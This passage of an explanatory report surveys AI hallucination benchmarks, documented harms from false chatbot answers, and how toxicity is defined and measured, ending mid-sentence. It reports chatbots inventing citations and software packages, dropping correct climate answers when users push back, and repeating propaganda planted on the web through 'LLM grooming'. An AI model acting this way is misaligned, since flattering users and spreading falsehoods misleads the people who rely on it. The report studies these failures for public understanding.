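4. A judge model decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

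To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead looks for packages and functions that do not exist, and counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds one. A model's overall average therefore combines a rate per claim with a rate per answer.

Two postgraduates spent around ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source was right and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. SAFE's agreement with them on the second question was 81.8%. The humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so some of these cases are hard to decide. A judge that differs from people on one claim in eight cannot show which of two models is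 better when their scores are a point or two apart, and nobody checked it against people in law or medicine.

Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at an average rate of 60.0% and GPT-5.2 with reasoning at 53.8%. Small models had higher rates, up to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. All of these models date from 2025, and newer generations have replaced them as the leading models.

Outside programming, hallucination rates tended to rise over the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming the rate fell, probably because follow-up requests were narrower, such as fixing one function rather than building a program, and left less to invent.

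### What web search changes

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5, but the effect varied greatly with the subject.

| HalluHard subject | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
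| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search did not reduce Opus 4.5's hallucinations on programming questions or GPT-5.2's on legal questions. On research questions, it cut wrong references from 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims to 7.0%, but unsupported content fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%. The typical failure with search is therefore citing a real paper that does not contain what the model attributes to it, and a user who only checks that the paper exists will miss the error. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to PDFs, which the models could find but not open. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers than Opus 4.5, which relied more on encyclopedic pages, and GPT-5.2's unsupported content fell only to 51.6%.

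Search-backed systems do much better on easier questions, though still far from perfectly. The AI company Oumi checked the summaries at the top of Google's results in 4,326 searches, the same as the number of questions in SimpleQA. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February, with Gemini 3.

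Search also helps when a question is about something invented, since finding no results is a good reason for a model to abstain. Jung and Gonen noticed this in commercial chatbots but expect less benefit for rare terms that return a few weak matches and for languages other than English. Hospitals and security agencies might not allow a model to search at all.

A retrieved page may also be wrong or out of date. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) warns that techniques that make a model follow its sources more closely can make an answer more faithful to those sources but less factually accurate. Huang concludes that researchers must measure faithfulness and accuracy separately, along with how informative the answers are and how many questions the model answers.

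### What longer reasoning changes

Users or developers can often set the length of a model's chain of thought. Some reasoning seems to help, but adding more has an uneven effect. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Fan and colleagues explain that models write longer and more detailed answers when they reason more, and each added detail could be wrong.

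The results on PhantomBench are also mixed on whether reasoning reduces hallucination. The reasoning models in the study generally hallucinated more than ordinary ones on questions that assumed an invented thing was real, but the two groups of models also differ in many other ways. When Jung and Gonen changed only the amount of reasoning in one model, GPT-OSS-20B, its hallucination rate on questions about where an invented term originated or was discovered fell from 72.7% at the low setting to 43.9% at the medium one. However, they counted only the runs that produced a final answer, and at the medium setting the model tended to reason until it hit the length limit.

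Higher effort settings bring only small gains for the newest models. Fable 5.2 scores 64 on AA-Omniscience at high effort, 65 at the next setting and 67 at the maximum. Its accuracy rises from 77% to 79%, and the number of wrong answers barely changes.

### From under 1% to over 60%

Reported hallucination rates below 1% and above 60% can both be accurate, even for closely related models. The results below all come from versions of GPT-5.

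| Test | What the percentage means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, without search | Unsupported claims among all claims | About 1% |
| SimpleQA, with search | Questions without a correct answer | 4.9% |
| HalluHard, without search | Claims with a wrong or unsupportive citation, and programming answers with an invention | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience, without search | Wrong answers among those not fully correct | 81% |

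Much of the spread comes from the difficulty of the questions. LongFact covers subjects with plenty of material online, while the last two tests focus on obscure facts. The tests also define hallucination differently. A true statement with the wrong citation fails on HalluHard but passes on LongFact. The 81% is a share of only the AA-Omniscience questions that GPT-5 didn't answer correctly. It got 39% right, so its wrong answers were 0.81 × 61%, or about 49%, of all questions.

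Another choice is whether to count claims or whole responses. The figures reported for GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's realistic prompts are 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. If each claim has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among n claims is

1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ

This reaches 5.8% when n is about 7.4, so the two figures would fit responses of about seven claims each. In practice errors cluster, because a model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong at once. Responses must therefore contain more than seven claims on average. If they contained 20, for example, a faulty response would have nearly three errors on average.

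The conversion has a much larger effect when the rate per claim is high. With search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 29.6% of its claims on HalluHard's research questions. At that rate, an answer with seven independent claims would contain at least one hallucination 91% of the time.

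## False answers given to ordinary users

A false answer from a chatbot does little harm until somebody believes it, acts on it or passes it on. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, which reports on a large study of news answers. A pupil who repeated this in an essay would not be lying, nor would a classmate who copied it without knowing that it came from a chatbot.

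### Misinformation and disinformation

Misinformation can be an honest mistake or a deliberate lie, though some writers use the word only for honest mistakes. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. A propagandist's lie and a chatbot's error can have identical wording, so the text alone does not show which it is.

Misinformation is hardest to distinguish from disinformation when a chatbot repeats a story that somebody planted. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 NewsGuard tested chatbots on a claim from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation (an organised, covert effort to shift public opinion or behaviour). The claim was that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The people who invented this story were spreading disinformation. If a chatbot finds it on a site that looks like a news outlet and repeats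 it as fact, the answer is misinformation, because the company that runs the chatbot did not intend to deceive anyone. A user who believes the answer and forwards it is also spreading misinformation.

The people who planted the story, however, wanted this result. The chatbot spreads it for them, as a newspaper does when it prints a forged letter in good faith, so any measure of the operation's reach should include the chatbot's answers. If the company learns that its chatbot repeats the story and does nothing, it is negligent, though not deceitful.

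### Ordinary questions about news and money

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of AI assistants on ordinary questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them to trip up the assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion.

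They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, including some that gave no sources at all. Accuracy problems came second, at 20%. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three products averaged about 34%.

Some of the accuracy problems were serious. When asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, ChatGPT wrote that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the Swiss broadcaster's article it cited reported that the EU was reluctant to criticise the country. Simple factual questions caused fewer problems. Excluding sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump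 was starting a trade war.

The study could overstate or understate the errors users normally see. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would add and which gave the assistants another instruction they could fail to follow. The journalists marking the answers also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers, which may have made them stricter. On the other hand, the organisers chose the questions well in advance and on topics the broadcasters had covered, so few concerned breaking news, where assistants are known to struggle.

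In a similar test the BBC had run a few months earlier, 51% of answers had a significant problem. In the BBC's part of the study, the share fell to 37%. Developers have since replaced the models behind all four assistants, so the figures are best read as a baseline for mid-2025.

In a newer, smaller British test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Repeating the questions can reveal answers that change from one day to the next. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation on sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But chatbots repeatedly gave old figures or policies as current and presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. Such errors matter to someone working out what benefits they can claim.

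Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that 17 current models failed 57% of the time on 121 questions about money, each asked five times. The company behind the study, Saturn, supplies AI to financial advisers and therefore has an interest in the result. It also marked strictly, failing any answer that left out a required figure, rule, warning or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% of the failures, or roughly 3.5% of all answers, and outdated rules about 1.3%. Over half of the failures were omissions or otherwise incomplete answers, so the 57% greatly overstates how often the models gave false answers. Leaving out a tax deadline can still cost a user as much as inventing one.

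### Questions built on a false claim

NewsGuard instead starts with provably false claims that are already circulating and records how often chatbots repeat them. Ten leading chatbots did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The last two rows below follow from these figures.

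| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots gave more false answers and more acceptable ones. If they had answered every question in 2025 but repeated false claims in the same share of answers as before, the rate of false answers would have risen from 18% to 26%. So roughly half of the increase came from answering more questions. The other half has at least two possible causes. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that the chatbots had gained access to the web, where the false claims were circulating. The questions they used to decline may also have been the hardest ones.

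These percentages don't measure how often chatbots err in everyday use, because most people rarely ask about a fresh hoax. NewsGuard also puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants help spreading it. The third tests whether the model will write disinformation on request. With ten claims, each chatbot gets only 30 prompts, so the rates The Decoder gives for the two best performers, 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, amount to three and five bad answers. That difference is too small to rank them.

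Audits also define failure differently. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), an audit in seven languages, reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, but it counted refusals as failures. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time in January 2026. That is lower than in August 2025, but each audit uses only ten claims, so an easier batch could explain the difference.

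Chatbots did better than search engines in a comparison that NPR and NewsGuard ran in August 2026. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one of the 30 questions. Russia had shelled a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv in June, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All six chatbots caught the falsehood. Huo writes that the oldest of the false narratives had appeared only in December 2025.

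In the same month, Full Fact (2026) published an analysis in which several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online. They did so both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on those claims. The two results are compatible because the events differ in how widely they are reported. A strike on a famous monastery draws reporters from many countries, so a chatbot that searches the web will find good accounts of it, but a fake picture shared in a few social media groups may have been checked by only one charity or not at all.

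### Correct answers that give way

Chatbots may abandon correct answers when users object to them. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which covers up to 33 models. The best models answered between 88% and 96% of textbook questions correctly. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers also challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its correct answers, and some eventually endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

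Das (2026), *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, found that models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed with their answers. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. If the changed answers explain the whole fall, about 26 in every 100 answers changed at that point (0.8 × 33, the midpoint of the range).

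Because the researchers objected only to correct answers, the test could record harm from an objection but no benefit. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) argues that tests of sycophancy should also report how often an objection leads a model to correct a mistake. It found that when models have room to finish reasoning, self-correction becomes the larger of the two effects. The balance depends on how accurate the model is to begin with. If a is its accuracy before the objection, c the share of right answers it abandons and r the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

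accuracy afterwards = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)r

A user's objections do net harm when they lead a model to abandon more right answers than it corrects wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time, abandons a fifth of its right answers and corrects two-fifths of its wrong ones loses 12 percentage points of accuracy but gains 16. A model that is right 90% of the time and abandons a third of its right answers loses 30 points, and it could gain at most 10 even if it corrected every mistake. Models start out accurate on well-established climate science, so abandoning right answers on the scale that UNESCO reported does net harm there, however many wrong answers they correct.

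The formula also assumes that users object to right and wrong answers equally often. Somebody who believes that climate change is a hoax will object mainly when the chatbot is right, and a firm answer matters most for that person. Global Witness, a campaign group, ran a similar test on three chatbots using two invented users. One distrusted vaccines and relied on online influencers, while the other liked scientists and relied on institutions and mainstream media. The Nerve reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, recommended the first user influencers who claim that the environmental movement caused the Holocaust. Grok also invented a UN study when asked about net zero. All three chatbots gave the second user reasonably balanced information. A test with two invented users is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the UNESCO finding.

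The UNESCO study also found that models made errors without being pressured. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that even the strongest models scored only 71% to 77% when judging whether a piece of evidence supported a scientific claim. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English but 78.3% in Swahili, so a Swahili speaker would get nearly twice as many wrong answers to the same questions.

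### Planted stories

Chatbots draw on text from the web, so propagandists can try to influence their answers by publishing there. The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, and suggested that the articles were meant for the software that collects text for language models. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

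Planted articles could influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. If they get into a model's training text, each copy of a claim makes the model slightly more likely to repeat it, though 3.6 million articles are a small fraction of what a large model is trained on. The second way, through web search, is quicker. A chatbot that looks up an obscure claim and finds only planted pages will probably base its answer on them, so a propagandist needs only a handful of articles if nobody else has written about the subject.

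NewsGuard's tests suggested that planting false stories online can get chatbots to repeat them. In June 2024, before most chatbots could search the web as well as they do now, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reported that leading chatbots repeated stories from fake American local news sites in a third of their responses. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, created the sites. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had carried, and again about a third of the answers repeated them.

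Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues doubted that this showed successful grooming. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), they put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to Pravda sites, and most of those described the source as unverified or disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions on topics that reputable outlets had barely covered, so the researchers attributed them to these gaps, or "data voids", rather than to manipulation.

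The gap between 33% and 5% is due in large part to the questions. NewsGuard selected stories that it knew the network had pushed, and some of its prompts asked for the falsehood outright, while the second team mixed claims that the network had covered with more widely known ones. The data-void explanation persuasively accounts for why planted pages turn up, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because anyone who invents a story creates a void that no reputable outlet has filled. A quick, findable correction helps, though Full Fact's experience shows that even this does not always work. Propagandists are meanwhile adding more planted pages, and Huo reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more since its operators began using generative AI.

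### Courtrooms, consultancies and software

Courts have the clearest record of harm, because judges and opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer for a man suing an airline over a knee injury used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm a total of $5,000, in part because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

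Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It passed 500 cases in late 2025 and has kept growing. Many of them involve people who represented themselves. The count can't be used to track the models' hallucination rate, because it also rises when more people use chatbots for legal work and when judges become more alert. It also leaves out any invented material that nobody noticed.

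A chatbot can mislead a customer who has done nothing careless, as happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, and it told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, reasoning that a company is responsible for everything on its website. People often cite the case as an example of hallucination, but the chatbot may not have used a language model. The conversation took place around the time ChatGPT first appeared, and Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The ruling is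 still relevant to language models because the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the software worked.

False answers are harder to spot when a respected name is attached to them. In 2025 the Australian government published a report on its welfare penalties system, commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations still stood.

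Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and attackers can exploit this by publishing malicious code under the invented names. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that anyone can publish in a public library and that programmers install by name. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and found that about a fifth of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had led to an invented package, 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten repetitions.

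An attacker can collect package names that chatbots invent and publish malicious packages under them. In 2024 Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, tested this with an empty package under a name that chatbots kept inventing, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. The models in Spracklen's study are now old, but newer ones still invented packages and functions in the HalluHard test. Most invented names do no lasting harm because the installation fails, but the few that somebody has registered are dangerous.

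### Defamation suits

Some false answers harm people who never used the chatbot. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters was being sued for embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. The journalist had seen the warnings about errors, checked the claim and did not believe it. The Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in the same position would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found no proof that OpenAI had been negligent or that Walters had suffered a loss.

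Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025. It alleged that an AI summary above the search results wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts after reading this. If the company can prove this, it will have shown that people believed the falsehood and acted on it, which Walters could not do. Another claimant, the activist Robby Starbuck, settled with Meta in August 2025, so that dispute produced no ruling on who is liable.

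### Whether users check

Research on how people respond to AI answers often conflates scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (consulting another source) and reliance (using the answer in a decision). A review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey, which Analysis Group (2026) summarises, separates them. A person can distrust an answer and still use it because checking is too much trouble.

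Surveys suggest that people who use AI for facts are not very sceptical. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. Of those who used it for factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. Yet only 21% cited more reliable information as a reason for using AI, while 64% cited speed and ease. People who use AI to save time are unlikely to spend more time than they saved on checking its answers.

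Few users follow the links in AI answers. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. If errors are spread evenly among users, three-quarters of false answers would get past this check even if everyone who clicks caught every error. People can verify answers in other ways, such as a separate search, but they may also exaggerate how often they click. When the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches were probably too trivial to be worth checking.

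Answers are also hard to check. The journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single one could take several hours, because links led to the wrong page or to one that did not support the claim, and some lists of sources were too long to be useful. A programmer can find out within seconds that a package does not exist, and a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, but someone who asks whether Orbán is a dictator has no such quick test. They would have to read the cited article closely to notice that it contradicts the answer.

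## What toxicity is and how it is measured

Words that are an insult from a stranger can be a joke from a friend, so testers cannot look up whether a sentence is toxic the way a lawyer can look up whether a court case exists. They have to choose a definition of toxicity before they can measure it, and the definitions in use differ enough to change the results.

### Rude, hateful or harassing

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Jigsaw defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and "likely to make people leave a discussion". The service gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later used it to test their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data, according to Tech Brew's *How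 Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found two problems with its definition of toxicity. The definition requires text to be both rude and off-putting, but Jigsaw's instructions let the people labelling training examples mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. The definition also assumes that abuse drives people away, but in one experiment, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, so abuse evidently keeps some readers interested.

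Definitions of hate speech depend more on the target than on the tone. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or disability, while harassment can have any target. OpenAI's moderation service, a free classifier for developers, scores the two separately. According to its documentation, hateful content about chess players is harassment because they are not a protected group. Anthropic's usage policy bans promoting discrimination against people for a protected attribute. AILuminate, a family of safety tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a hate category for replies that demean or dehumanise people because of such characteristics.

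A stereotype is a generalisation about a group, and it can be flattering. "Asian students are good at maths" contains no insult, so Perspective's definition does not cover it, yet a teacher who believes it may overlook a struggling Asian pupil. Developers tend to test for stereotypes separately. Anthropic, for example, uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Some of its questions give too little information to tell, say, which of two people committed a theft, and the test records whether the model picks the stereotyped answer.

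### Quotation, fiction and polite contempt

| Text | Toxic by Perspective's definition? | Hate speech? |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a gay man" | No | No |
| A slur that members of a group use among themselves | Not if nobody present minds | No |
| A slur that a historian quotes in order to explain it | Not for most readers | No |
| A racist speech by the villain of a novel | Yes, if read alone | Yes, if read alone |
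| An insult about somebody's chess | Yes | No, but it may be harassment |
| A courteous essay claiming that one race is less intelligent | Disputed, because the tone is polite | Yes |

Most of these verdicts depend on something outside the text. Hartmann and colleagues describe the errors that result when a classifier receives only the text. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because it names an identity. Perspective also tends to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate, and to miss hate that readers need background knowledge to recognize.

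Even a human judge who can see the whole conversation finds it hard to decide whether fiction is toxic. A novelist who asks for a bigot's dialogue usually wants readers to despise the character, but someone who asks for ten pages of the bigot's speech and no story may only want the hateful text.

The most serious gap in a definition of toxicity based on rudeness is that it misses polite but demeaning text, which can do more harm than a swearword. Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues built a test set called ToxiGen for this problem in 2022. They had GPT-3 write 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, some demeaning and some harmless, with few slurs or swearwords in either kind. For part of the set, they steered GPT-3 towards statements that a toxicity classifier would misjudge. Classifiers do badly on such text if they rely on offensive words or treat every mention of a minority as a sign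 of toxicity.

### How abuse can follow a harmless prompt

A base model continues a text much as its training text would, and some of that training text was abusive. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic by Perspective's score, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums. At least 40,000 of the documents had also appeared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later restricted.

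A harmless opening can lead to abuse even if the chance of it is small at each token. Suppose a model has a 0.05% chance of starting an insult at each token. Over a 20-token continuation, the chance of at least one insult is 1 − 0.9995²⁰, or about 1%. Because the model builds on what it has already written, one insult can make the rest of the passage abusive.

Some prompts make toxic output more likely. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five of the models they tested to produce text with a toxicity score of at least 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase, such as "full of".

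An experiment with GPT-2 confirms that training text affects how toxic a model's output is. Given a harmless prompt, the original model had a 48% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered that chance to 23%, while further training on toxic documents instead raised it to 77%.

### RealToxicityPrompts

These percentages come from a test that Gehman and colleagues introduced, which was the standard for several years. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective scored them.

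The researchers calculated two measures. The average worst score is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts that produced at least one continuation with a score of 0.5 or more.

| Model | Average worst score, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
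| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, in web style | 0.52 | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, in Wikipedia style | 0.49 | 44% | 82% |

Both measures describe the most toxic of many continuations, which can score much higher than a typical one. If 24 continuations score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the highest score is 0.9 but the average is about 0.13. The Galactica team reported averages on the same prompts, so its results cannot be compared with those in the table.

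If each continuation has an independent 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵). GPT-3's 50% would correspond to a 2.7% chance per continuation if every harmless prompt were equally risky. Some prompts are much riskier than others, so the average chance per continuation must be higher than 2.7%. Even 2.7% is too high for a product. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a later language model, warns that one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for applications.

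The same arithmetic magnifies the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything abusive would still fail on 22% of prompts. Three of the researchers judged 100 passages by GPT-2 and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them. For 100 web documents written by people, the agreement was 88%.

Half of the original sentences had a toxicity score above 0.5, but only about 22,000 of the resulting prompts did, so more than a third of the "harmless" prompts must be the first halves of toxic sentences. A model that predicted the web's next words perfectly would often continue these prompts with toxic text. The prompts are therefore a good stress test, but a user who starts an ordinary sentence runs a much smaller risk than the table suggests.

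Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic without retraining it. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced the toxicity probability on harmless prompts only from 48% to 43%, since a model can be abusive without those words. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it writes, appeared to work best, lowering the probability to 17%. But PPLM was so slow that the researchers sampled only ten continuations per prompt. With 25, the probability could have been as high as 37%, so PPLM may not have been better than further training on non-toxic text.

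All the models in the table were base models from 2018 to 2020. Developers now put chatbots through post-training before release, and most people give them requests rather than half-sentences to finish.

### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of hate speech were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. The bias came partly from the people who had labelled the examples. Labellers who were told that a tweet was in African-American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

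Perspective has the same bias, according to Hartmann and colleagues, but Jigsaw published too little about its labellers and their instructions for outsiders to find the cause. The service also performs unevenly across languages. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It reads only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, so abuse that starts in the second paragraph of a long answer may not affect the score.

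Perspective's scores are also easy to misread as probabilities. Gehman and colleagues treated a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the text was toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If s is the score and π is the share of texts that are toxic in the collection at hand, the corrected probability is

sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

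When π is 50%, a text that scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of being toxic. In a collection where 2% of texts are toxic, the chance is only 4.5%. If a developer improves a model until 0.1% of its output is toxic, the chance falls to 0.2%. The formula assumes that the scores are accurate for the balanced collection and that the new texts resemble those in it. As models improve, a larger share of the text that a classifier flags is therefore harmless.

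A DeepMind study by Johannes Welbl and colleagues (2021) found this pattern. After the researchers had strongly reduced a model's toxicity, human raters often disagreed with the high scores that Perspective still gave to some of its output. Reducing toxicity also made the models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

A developer who runs Perspective over the training text and deletes whatever it flags also deletes harmless writing by and about the groups it over-flags. If the developer then tests the finished model with Perspective, the model scores better if it avoids such writing. Hartmann and colleagues argue that when Perspective is used for both steps, the test can no longer reveal Perspective's errors.

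Results from different years are also hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. A developer could therefore have reported progress that came entirely from a change in Perspective. When researchers rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a well-known toxicity ranking.

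### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It is not offering help with migration. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to score a new model's output with Perspective and compare it with older results. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections, so researchers will still be able to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts.

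The possible replacements share some of its faults. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on data released by Jigsaw and, according to its documentation, scores swearing as toxic regardless of intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name that developers use to call it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open classifiers built on language models, let the tester define harmful text in the prompt. This suits testers who need to distinguish hate from rudeness, but testers who write different prompts will measure different things.

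### Testing replies to harmful requests

Developers have largely moved from testing how a model continues a sentence to testing how it responds to a harmful request. A test prompt might ask for a message to humiliate a classmate or a joke that demeans immigrants, and a judge model checks whether the reply breaks the developer's rules. OpenAI reports the result as a safe completion rate, the share of prompts that get a reply within the rules. The model can stay within the rules without refusing, for example by writing a joke about the absurdity of visa forms instead.

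A model that refused everything would have a safe completion rate of 100%. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Harmless requests about hate are common. A content moderator may need to know what a slur means, and a court interpreter may need to translate a threat exactly.

The trade-off is easiest to see in biology, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for both kinds of request:

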